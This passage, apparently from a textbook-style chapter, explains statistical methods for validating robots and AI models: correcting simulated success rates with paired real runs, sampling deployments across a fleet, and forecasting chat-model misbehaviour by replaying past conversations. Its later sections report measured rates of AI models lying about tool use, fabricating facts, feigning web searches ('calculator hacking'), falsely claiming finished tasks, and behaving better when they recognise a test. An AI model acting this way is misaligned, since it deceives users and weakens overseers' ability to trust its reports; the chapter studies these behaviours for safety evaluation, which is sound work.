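Zhan and colleagues tested whether adding a second public simulator, S5-HES, could catch false clearances without more real tests. They used 160 cases for which they already had real results. S5-HES and SimuHome gave the same result in every case that both could evaluate, so the second simulator caught none of SimuHome's false clearances.

S5-HES runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not test the 40 cases with a delay of 0.05 seconds. In SimuHome, 30 of 160 passes (18.75%) were false clearances according to the camera. If the developer accepts only cases that pass in both simulators, the rate falls slightly to 21 of 120 (17.5%). This drop came entirely from excluding the 40 cases, since S5-HES caught no failures.

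The earlier MultiSim study used agreement between simulators to remove false alarms, and it may work well for that. But agreement can't reveal a failure whose cause is missing from both simulators, such as the time a real light takes to go dark.

### Correcting a simulated average with paired runs

Paired runs can also correct a simulated success rate. Badithela and colleagues do this with a method called SureSim, which uses *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique for combining many predictions with a few real measurements.

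For each environment in the fleet, let Y be the real score and f the score in a simulation built to match it. Both lie between 0 and 1. Then

mean of Y = (mean of f) + (mean of Y − f)

This holds for any simulator, however bad, because f cancels out. The company can estimate the first mean from a large number N of simulated sites and the second from a small number n of paired sites:

estimate = (average of f over N simulated sites) + (average of Y − f over n paired sites)

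The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If both sets of sites are random draws from the fleet, the estimate is right on average.

Suppose the company simulates thousands of warehouse sites and finds an average success rate of 0.97. It also runs the same tests in simulation and in reality at 50 randomly sampled sites. Real success is 0.04 lower on average at these sites, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The corrected estimate is 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93. The standard error of the correction is 0.2/√50, or about 0.028. With thousands of simulated sites, the error in the simulated average is negligible, so the 95% interval is 0.93 ± 1.96 × 0.028, or roughly 0.87 to 0.99.

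The uncorrected figure of 0.97 would have looked much more precise because it rests on thousands of runs. The corrected interval is wide because only 50 sites provided real-world data, and more simulation can't make it narrower than those sites allow.

Adding simulation narrows the interval only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. The variance of the estimate is Var(Y)/n with n real sites and no simulator, and Var(Y − f)/n with a simulator and a very large N. If each of the 50 sites contributed one pass-or-fail run, the real scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.93 × 0.07), or 0.255, compared with 0.2 for the differences. Without simulation, the company would then need about 50 × (0.255/0.2)² = 81 real sites to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

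By the same argument, the original 1,000 runs at 60 milliseconds add nothing to the estimate if the company uses only the nominal environment. They all passed, so f is 1 for every site, and the estimate becomes 1 + (average of Y − 1), which is just the average of Y. A simulator can improve the estimate only if the company changes its settings to match each site, so that the simulated score is lower at the sites where real robots do worse.

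### What SureSim saved and where it did not help

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm that picked up about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored partial as well as full success. For each estimate, they used 60 paired tests and up to 700 or 2,100 additional simulated objects, and repeated the calculation with 100 random selections of pairs.

To match the paired runs more closely, they used the same random seed in both. They also averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square, because a small difference in position can determine whether a grasp succeeds.

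With only 60 pairs, the usual normal approximation can be unreliable, so they calculated 90% intervals with a betting method. For each possible value of the mean, the method tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value at fair odds. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The interval therefore excludes every value against which the gambler does so.

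| Policy tested | Correlation | Mean real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, simulation made the estimate worse before any hedging, because the differences between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores. The real robot succeeded in almost every test, so its scores hardly varied, and the few simulated failures did not match the real ones.

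This failure matters for safety claims, which are usually about systems that rarely fail. If real failures are rare, the real scores have little variance for a simulator to explain. The simulator can help only if simulated failures occur at the same sites as real ones, and a few false alarms can outweigh that benefit. The saving of 20% to 25% came from policies with mean scores of 0.25 and 0.83, which are too low for release in safety-critical work.

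Other researchers have built on the method. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which evaluates fine manipulation by robots, uses the same correction, with real trials chosen uniformly at random. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulation with intervals that remain valid at every point during testing, though their published examples are synthetic. With such intervals, a company could check the result after each real run and stop once the interval is narrow enough, without weakening the guarantee.

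### Giving the simulator a weight

SureSim subtracts the full simulated score from each real one, even if the simulator is poor. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a weight β, using a technique called *control variates*:

estimate = (average of Y − βf over n pairs) + (average of βf over N simulated runs)

With β = 1, this is the estimator above. With β = 0, it ignores the simulator. The best value depends on how strongly simulated and real scores correlate. If ρ is that correlation, the best β gives a variance of

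(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by at most 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 by at most 81%. In theory, using the best β never gives a higher variance than using real runs alone. For the π0 policy in the last row of the table, the best β would have been close to zero, so the method would have relied almost entirely on the real scores.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, tested this on recorded drives and simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 paired scenes and 781 additional simulated ones. The paired real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and using the simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. They calculate that an equally precise estimate from real driving alone would have needed 807 scenes,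 almost six times the 138 they used.

This is a favourable case for simulation because each simulated scene reconstructed a real one with the same driving policy, and the closest distance to another car is easier to reproduce than a rare crash. The estimate is also an average distance, which can be large even if a few vehicles come dangerously close.

The method barely reduced the number of real runs needed for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues compared how closely the robot kept to a commanded speed in 200 real runs and their simulated counterparts. The correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by only about 0.3%. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, so 145 pairs would match the precision of 200 real runs. But the 50 training pairs also required real runs,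 which brings the total to 195.

Badithela and colleagues criticise *Sim2Val* for treating the variance it estimates from the pairs as exact when it calculates its intervals. With few pairs, the estimated variance can be too low and the interval too narrow. In their tests, which used one simulator in place of reality, *Sim2Val*'s intervals contained the true mean less often as they added more simulated runs. SureSim's intervals don't depend on an estimated variance being correct, but they are valid only if the sampling assumptions hold.

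### Real sites drawn at random from the fleet

Both guarantees depend on the sampling condition mentioned earlier. For a claim about the fleet average, the company must choose real deployments independently and at random from the whole fleet. It has to make sure that this sample of sites is representative, instead of assuming that its nominal environment is.

Suppose the real success rate is 0.01 below the simulated rate at 90% of sites and 0.30 below it at the other 10%, which have slow networks. The average difference is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039, so if the simulated rate is 0.97, the fleet's true rate is about 0.93. If the company paired simulated and real runs only at 50 sites that volunteered, all with good networks, it would find an average difference of 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between sites, it would estimate the fleet's success rate at 0.96, with a 95% interval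 of about 0.95 to 0.97. This interval is much narrower than the one in the earlier example, but it excludes the true rate.

The company could not detect this from the paired results, and more runs at the same 50 sites would narrow the interval further. As with the measurements described earlier, the company has to draw the sites at random from its full register and test every site it draws.

The simulated sites have to represent the same fleet as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues could not fully ensure this, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They treated their 120 objects as a stand-in for the real distribution and took the additional simulated objects from another collection, after removing types that had no real counterpart. In the second test in the table, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional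 ones, so the correction moves the estimate from the real average of 0.825 to about 0.78. If the additional objects are simply harder, this shift is an error that the confidence interval doesn't cover.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in driving, where companies tend to collect data on interesting or safety-critical situations. If a company knows how much more likely it was to record these situations than others, it can correct for this with importance weights, within the limits described earlier.

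Random sampling also determines what counts as one observation. A thousand paired runs on one robot give an accurate correction for that robot, but for the fleet they count as one observation because they all come from one site. The next section works out how many sites are enough. Developers of chat models can get pairs more easily by replaying past conversations with a new model, as the section on forecasting explains.

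Even with a perfect sample, both methods support only a claim about the fleet's average. In the example above, one site in ten has a slow network and a much larger gap between simulated and real success. A random sample of 50 sites should include about five of these, and the company would see their larger gaps if it looked at each site's paired results separately.

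## How many deployments must be sampled

Runs on the same robot are correlated, because anything unusual about that robot affects all of them. A similar problem arises in surveys and trials that recruit people in groups, such as the patients of one clinic, and the statistical methods used for those studies also work for robots and sites.

### Runs at the same site

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the results from one deployment are. For runs that pass or fail, it is the between-deployment variance divided by the total variance of a single run's result:

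ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Here pᵢ is the true failure rate of deployment i and p̄ is the fleet's mean. If every deployment has the same rate, ρ is 0. If each one either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1. With m runs at each deployment, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for the same number of independent runs. The ratio is called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

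Suppose the company makes 100 runs at each of 10 randomly chosen sites, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 92 independent ones. Making ten times as many runs at the same sites would raise that only to about 99, and no number of runs there could raise it above 10/0.1 = 100. Spreading the original 1,000 runs evenly over 100 sites would raise it to about 526. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* applies the same reasoning to a national health survey, noting that adding places is more efficient than examining more people in each.

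Their earlier data suggested a ρ between 0.005 and 0.036. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. A fleet of machines can be far outside that range. In the warehouse with the sharp limit at 100 milliseconds, each robot either always fails or never fails, so ρ is 1 and 1,000 runs on ten robots give no more information than one run on each.

The formula applies to software too. If a developer reads 10,000 logged conversations from five corporate customers, and ρ between customers is 0.1, the logs provide at most as much information as 50 independent conversations.

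### When every sampled deployment passes

The zero-failure bound for runs also works for deployments. Suppose the company picks k deployments at random, tests each one thoroughly, and finds that all of them meet the standard. If a share q of a large fleet falls short, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^k. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Deployments sampled, all meeting the standard | Upper bound on the share that do not |
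|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One excellent result from a randomly chosen robot is compatible with a fleet in which 19 out of 20 robots fall short. If the company plans to tolerate one bad deployment in its sample, it must sample 93 deployments instead of 59 to keep the upper bound on the fleet's share of bad deployments at 5%.

A fleet of 200 needs a slightly smaller sample, because each robot tested leaves fewer untested. If ten of the 200 are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is C(190, n)/C(200, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is 5.2% for n = 50 and 4.9% for n = 51, so if 51 sampled robots all pass, the company can rule out ten or more bad ones with 95% confidence. To rule out four or more, 105 robots would have to pass. To rule out even one, 190 would have to pass, so a claim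 that every robot meets the standard requires testing nearly all of them.

These figures assume that a bad robot never passes its own test. If the test catches a bad robot with probability d, the large-fleet bound becomes (1 − 0.05^(1/k))/d. If a bad robot fails in 0.3% of its runs, a test of 1,000 runs catches it about 95% of the time, so 59 robots that all pass give a bound of 5.2%. With 100 runs on each robot, the test catches it 26% of the time and the bound rises to 19%.

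### The average deployment and the next one

More often, the sampled deployments will have a range of failure rates. The *random-effects model* treats the true rate at deployment i as

pᵢ = μ + uᵢ

where μ is the fleet mean and uᵢ is that deployment's own deviation, with variance τ². This τ² is the between-deployment variance. The observed rates vary more than the true ones because each also contains chance error from a limited number of runs. To estimate τ², the company subtracts the average variance due to chance from the variance of the observed rates.

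Suppose 100 runs at each of ten sites produce 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13 failures. The mean rate is 6%. In squared percentage points, the variance of the observed rates is 13.3, and chance accounts for about 5.6 of it. The remaining 7.7 estimates the variance of the true rates across sites, so τ, their standard deviation, is about 2.8 percentage points.

The company can now calculate two intervals. A *confidence interval* gives the uncertainty in the fleet mean, here 3.4% to 8.6%. A *prediction interval* gives the likely range of the true rate at the next deployment. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

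μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

The hats mark estimates, SE is the standard error, and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. For the ten sites, the interval is 6 ± 2.31 × √(7.7 + 1.3), or about −1% to 13%. Since a rate can't be negative, the practical range is 0% to 13%.

An insurer of the whole fleet would use the confidence interval, but a customer about to install a robot needs the prediction interval. Sampling more sites shrinks the confidence interval towards zero. The prediction interval can shrink only to about 6% ± 5.5%, because the sites differ from one another.

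The impossible lower limit comes from the formula's assumption that true rates follow a normal distribution. In the warehouse with the sharp limit, that assumption can make the interval seriously misleading. A random sample of ten robots would include none of the dangerous ones 79% of the time. Every observed rate and the estimate of τ² would then be zero, so the prediction interval would run from 0% to 0%. The bound in the table above doesn't assume a normal distribution, and it would still allow up to 26% of the robots to be dangerous.

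### One prediction model in four health systems

Some of the clearest published evidence of variation between sites comes from hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which makes the software, says 731 US hospitals use this version. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

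The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The table also shows the score at which an alert would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and the share of flagged visits that involved sepsis.

| Health system | AUROC (95% interval) | Alert score | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
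| Michigan | 0.82 (0.81 to 0.83) | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 (0.85 to 0.86) | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 (0.90 to 0.91) | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 (0.92 to 0.93) | 35 | 20% |

Each interval is very narrow because each system contributed tens of thousands of visits. A hospital could not have learned about the difference between systems from any one of these intervals. An alert score chosen at Emory would miss more than 40% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

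The four AUROCs have a mean of 0.87 and a between-site standard deviation of about 0.05. The prediction interval for a fifth system runs from about 0.49 to 0.98, which covers everything from a useless model to an almost perfect one. It is calculated on the log-odds scale to keep it between 0 and 1. Much of its width comes from having only four sites, which makes the t multiplier 4.3. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a study of how well confidence and prediction intervals perform, recommends reporting both but warns that they need caution in some situations. It suggests comparing several methods for the confidence interval when sites are few and very different.

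Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three sites. Wong and colleagues describe their results as consistent with that, but only one of their four systems falls inside Epic's range. Two did better and one did slightly worse, which suggests that the range from three sites is a poor guide to the result at a fourth.

Two features of the study complicate the comparison with a fleet. Each system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the spread was measured after local adaptation. The prediction interval also assumes a random sample of the systems that use the model, but the four systems are where the researchers work.

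Pooling results across groups can hide differences between them. *Artificial intelligence based multispecialty mortality prediction models for septic shock* reports an AUC of 0.77 for four outside groups of patients combined. The AUC was between 0.78 and 0.81 in three of the groups and 0.66 in the fourth.

### Testing whether sites differ

A company might hope to show that its sites don't differ, so that it can treat all its runs as one sample. The usual heterogeneity test adds up the squared differences between each site's result and the mean, each divided by the variance expected from chance:

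Q = Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / sᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the observed result at site i, ȳ is the precision-weighted mean, and sᵢ² is the variance due to chance. If the sites are really identical, Q averages k − 1. I² = (Q − (k − 1))/Q estimates the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences. Analysts set I² to zero when Q is below k − 1. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of many models, reports an I² of 96% and warns against treating its pooled AUC of 0.794 as universally generalizable.

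With few sites, the test usually misses moderate differences. Suppose sites have a mean failure rate of 10% and a true standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so that some fail in 4% of runs and others in 16%. With 100 runs at each site, chance variation in the measured rates also has a standard deviation of about 3 points. A test at the 5% level would then detect the differences about 31% of the time with five sites and 72% with 20.

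Extra runs at the same sites do help here. With 1,000 runs at each of the five, the test would detect the differences about 93% of the time. But five sites would still give only a rough estimate of τ, and the company needs τ to predict results at a sixth site.

### Ninety-six training robots and two test robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an unusually large group of up to 96 real two-armed robots, all of one model and running a shared control policy. The robots practised tabletop tasks and pooled their successful attempts to improve the policy. The researchers then tested it on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 trials on each.

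The hardest task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, took two to three minutes. After training with 96 robots, the policy succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each of two test robots. The pooled success rate is 98.3%, with a 95% interval of about 94% to 99.5% if all 120 trials are treated as independent, but this interval describes only those two robots. Even if they were drawn at random and both met a standard of 90% success, the upper bound on the share of robots below that standard would be 78%.

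The two test robots behaved much alike. The largest gap in the main results was for an intermediate policy that succeeded at a phone-charging task 43 times on one robot and 28 times on the other. But those results include 54 such comparisons, and a standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a significant result at the 5% level in four of them, when chance alone would produce two or three.

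The training robots varied much more. During the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. Testing only the first pair would have given a very different impression from testing only the second. Part of this difference may come from their workstations or from changes to the policy during the day. The final policy might also have narrowed the gap. Even so, the training results are better evidence about variation in the fleet than the two matching scores of 59.

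Two robots are also too few to reliably find a problem that affects a minority of the fleet. Hardware faults interrupted 6 of the 96 robots during that run, and a random sample of two would include none of those six about 88% of the time.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a stool-assembly policy that was trained further with human corrections. When the corrections came from one robot, success on the test robots fell from 63% to under 2%. When they came from four robots, it rose to 80%. The paper suggests that the policy trained on one robot's corrections may have overfitted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits. If so, a test on the same robot would probably not have revealed the drop.

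### Sampling each part of the fleet

A company that knows some of the ways its deployments differ can use *stratified sampling*. It divides the fleet into groups, or strata, for example by hardware revision, site type or user type, and draws a random sample from each. To estimate the fleet's mean failure rate, it weights each stratum's sample mean by that stratum's share of the fleet.

Suppose 20 of the 200 warehouse robots have an older network card. A simple random sample of 20 robots would contain none of them about 11% of the time, while a sample stratified by card type always includes some. The company can take half its sample from the robots with older cards, because weighting each stratum by its share of the fleet corrects for this in the average. If rates vary more between strata than within them, stratifying usually also makes the estimate of the fleet mean more precise.

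Another reason to report results for each stratum is that an average can hide a group that got worse. Suppose all 200 robots fail in 4% of runs before a software update. After the update, the 180 newer robots fail in 1% of runs and the 20 older ones in 10%. The fleet average falls from 4% to 1.9%, so the update looks like a success, but the older robots fail two and a half times as often as before. For a software agent, the strata might be groups of users, such as the speakers of different dialects whose success rates differed by 11 points in the customer-service test described earlier.

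The hospital results suggest that hospital type may be a useful stratum. The model did worse in the two systems with only specialist referral centres, at Michigan and Oregon, than in the two that included community or safety-net hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that referral centres have more complex patients and more sepsis that begins during the hospital stay, which is harder to predict. This is plausible, but the pattern could also be chance. Four systems can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a label unrelated to performance would separate the best two from the worst two one time in three.

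Even with stratified sampling, a claim about a small group requires many deployments from that group. To show that at most 5% of deployments fall short in each of four large strata, a company needs to test 59 from each, or 236 in total, and find none that fall short. It should also choose the strata before seeing the results, because with enough ways to divide a fleet, some group will look bad by chance.

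### What such sampling costs

The obvious objection is that testing 59 real deployments costs far more than running a million simulations. Part of the answer is to make fewer runs at each site. If a site visit costs c times as much as one run, the most precise estimate of the fleet mean for a given budget uses this many runs per site:

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With c = 100 and ρ = 0.1, m is 30. The company could make 30 runs at each of 15 sites for slightly less than the cost of 100 runs at each of 10. Those 450 runs would be as informative as 115 independent runs, compared with 92 for the original 1,000. Matched simulations can reduce the number of real runs further, but the company still needs to sample the sites.

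Testing in many places doesn't have to require more trials. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven robot policies at seven universities that already had the same type of robot arm. Local evaluators chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded the one they preferred. The 612 comparisons ranked the policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 standard tasks, even when both methods used the same number of trials.

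Atreya and colleagues judged accuracy against a ranking from 4,284 trials, in which all seven policies attempted every task the evaluators had chosen. This favours their method, because the reference ranking covers the same scenes and tasks as the comparisons. They also report no success rates for individual universities, and the evaluators didn't sample tasks from any fleet. The study therefore supports the point about cost but can't provide a value of τ. Like the universities, a company with robots already in use doesn't have to build the test sites.

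A quick screening test on every unit can reveal more than a long test on a few. In the warehouse with the sharp limit, a single run on each of the 200 robots would find every dangerous one, whereas 1,000 runs on one robot would most likely find none. But a robot that fails in 5% of its runs would pass a single-run screen 95% of the time. The company could instead measure the control delay on every robot, which requires no collision tests, and then run full tests on a random sample of those that pass. The resulting claim would cover only screened robots, so each new robot would have to pass the screen before use.

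If the company still can't afford the sample, it can make a smaller claim. If ten randomly chosen deployments all pass, it can say with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the fleet meets the standard. It can also test a single stratum and limit its claim to that stratum. Where sites differ as much as the four health systems did, the developer may not be able to promise any useful level of performance at the next site, and each site then has to run its own test. Wong and colleagues recommend this to hospitals that want to use the sepsis model.

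## Forecasting behaviour in use and checking the forecast

Once a system is in use, every deployment produces results, including deployments the developer lacked the resources to test beforehand. The developer can use these results to check the whole inference from the simulated environment to the fleet. It writes down the failure rate it expects across the fleet before release, and afterwards compares this forecast with the rate measured in use. The difference reflects both the fidelity error and the representativeness error, so a badly wrong forecast refutes the validation claim even if nobody knows which error caused it.

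A forecast has to specify the fleet, the period, the collision rate and what counts as a collision. The warehouse company might forecast that its 200 robots will hit something in at most 0.3% of their runs in the first month, counting every contact that a robot's bumper records. It must count collisions the same way in the simulator. If the simulator counts every touch but the robots log only emergency stops, the logged rate will look low even if the forecast was far too optimistic. With the spread of delays described earlier, the true rate is 2.3%, so 10,000 runs across the fleet would produce about 230 collisions, compared with the forecast maximum of 30.

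### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, applied this test to chat models. They work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had access to its records of past conversations. Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
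2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another language model grade each reply against a fixed description of each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The first step draws a random sample of deployments, which here are conversation contexts, from the previous model's fleet instead of using a single nominal environment. OpenAI already has these conversations on file, whereas a robot company would have to visit sites to get such a sample. The replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model's answers. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

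The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from harassment to inventing tool results. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

### How close the forecasts came

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use past conversations chosen because they had made models misbehave. Among the categories that both methods covered and whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%.

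These percentages represent 12 of 13 cases for deployment simulation and 7 of 13 for the existing tests. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test prompts, so the tests predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing tests in 7. The 1.5-times cut-off also depends on the outcome, which a developer doesn't know in advance. Over all 27 cases, deployment simulation was right in 20 and the existing tests in 16.

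Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or about 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
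|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. It implied that the behaviour would become about 85% rarer than in GPT-5.2, but the behaviour became three times as common. By contrast, the forecast for lying about tools correctly showed a threefold rise, which no one could have predicted from the previous model's rate.

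The previous rates in the second column also serve as a forecast, because a developer can always assume that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat this baseline, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Their score measures how improbable the observed counts would be under each forecast. Simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Its error was smaller in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

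Two common behaviours, fabricating facts and lying about tools, dominate the average score. Excluding fabricated facts would have put simulation ahead of the baseline, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. The overall result is therefore weak evidence for or against simulation. The breakdown by size of change is more useful because a developer mainly needs a warning when a behaviour is about to get worse.

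The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts are this second set. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the existing tests (p = 0.13). The final comparison with the existing tests gives p = 0.047, but the team corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes and says that this result should not count as confirmation.

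### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated the error due to changed conversations from the error due to the replay environment. After release, they replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. The error of the forecast then splits into two factors:

forecast / rate in use = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / rate in use)

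In the first factor, the model and the replay environment stay the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations stay the same, so a difference beyond chance must come from the replay environment. The two factors express the earlier split into representativeness and fidelity errors as ratios.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was reply-generating software that differed from the real product's, and they have since changed it.

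Representativeness still matters. The error from changed conversations was small because the method starts from a random sample of real conversations, only a few months old, and because the models were successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains a major new ability, such as a new tool, and people start using it differently.

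A developer can estimate the environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with the model's known rates. This would reveal a general fault in the replay software but could miss a fault that affects only the new model. Similarly, a simulated kitchen scene that was accurate for one robot policy was off by 32 points for another.

Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in use. For most categories, they varied more from week to week within one model's period of use than between successive models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. The GPT-5.4 check covered only 12 to 26 March, so a forecast that was right for that period could be wrong by summer.

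### Behaviours nobody had listed

The automatic search also matters, because a fixed list of categories can't forecast a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their search would have found it before release. This is a single retrospective success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that a behaviour occurring in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. If there were up to ten new behaviours at least that common, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. This assumes that the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and a single success is weak evidence for that.

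Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, which would make a forecast too optimistic. The team had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or as a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that reveal a test, at least in chat.

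### When the model uses tools

An agent that edits files or sends requests is harder to replay, because its next step depends on what the tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees with Codex, the company's coding agent. Another model received the same opening with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. If it could only guess, it would choose the simulated one half the time. With a basic tool simulator, it did so in 11.6% of cases. The team then gave the simulator four further resources:

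- the original session, so that an identical request could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and their results
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost indistinguishable from guessing.

The result applies to one judge, a version of GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. Another judge might find differences that this one missed. The sessions also came from traffic for which OpenAI had a full record of the code, probably the easiest traffic to reconstruct. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gives more direct evidence. The rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars.

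OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has since reported results from a simulation of internal coding work. On more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison covers the work of one company's employees, so customers with other code, permissions and habits may see a different ratio.

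### Forecasts from older public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

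This is one of the few direct measurements of the error an unrepresentative sample introduces, because only the source of the conversations changed while the models and graders stayed the same. For ordinary chat, conversations two or three years old still gave a rough estimate of current rates.

The forecasts were much less accurate for agents. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, identified six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That figure must have been calculated differently from the paper's averages, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was a factor of 3.6. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because a separate statistical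 score was also significantly worse for the six categories.

This is probably because WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Reweighting could not fix this, just as reweighting runs at 60 milliseconds could not show what happens at 100.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For one category, presenting uncertain information as certain, the error roughly tripled.

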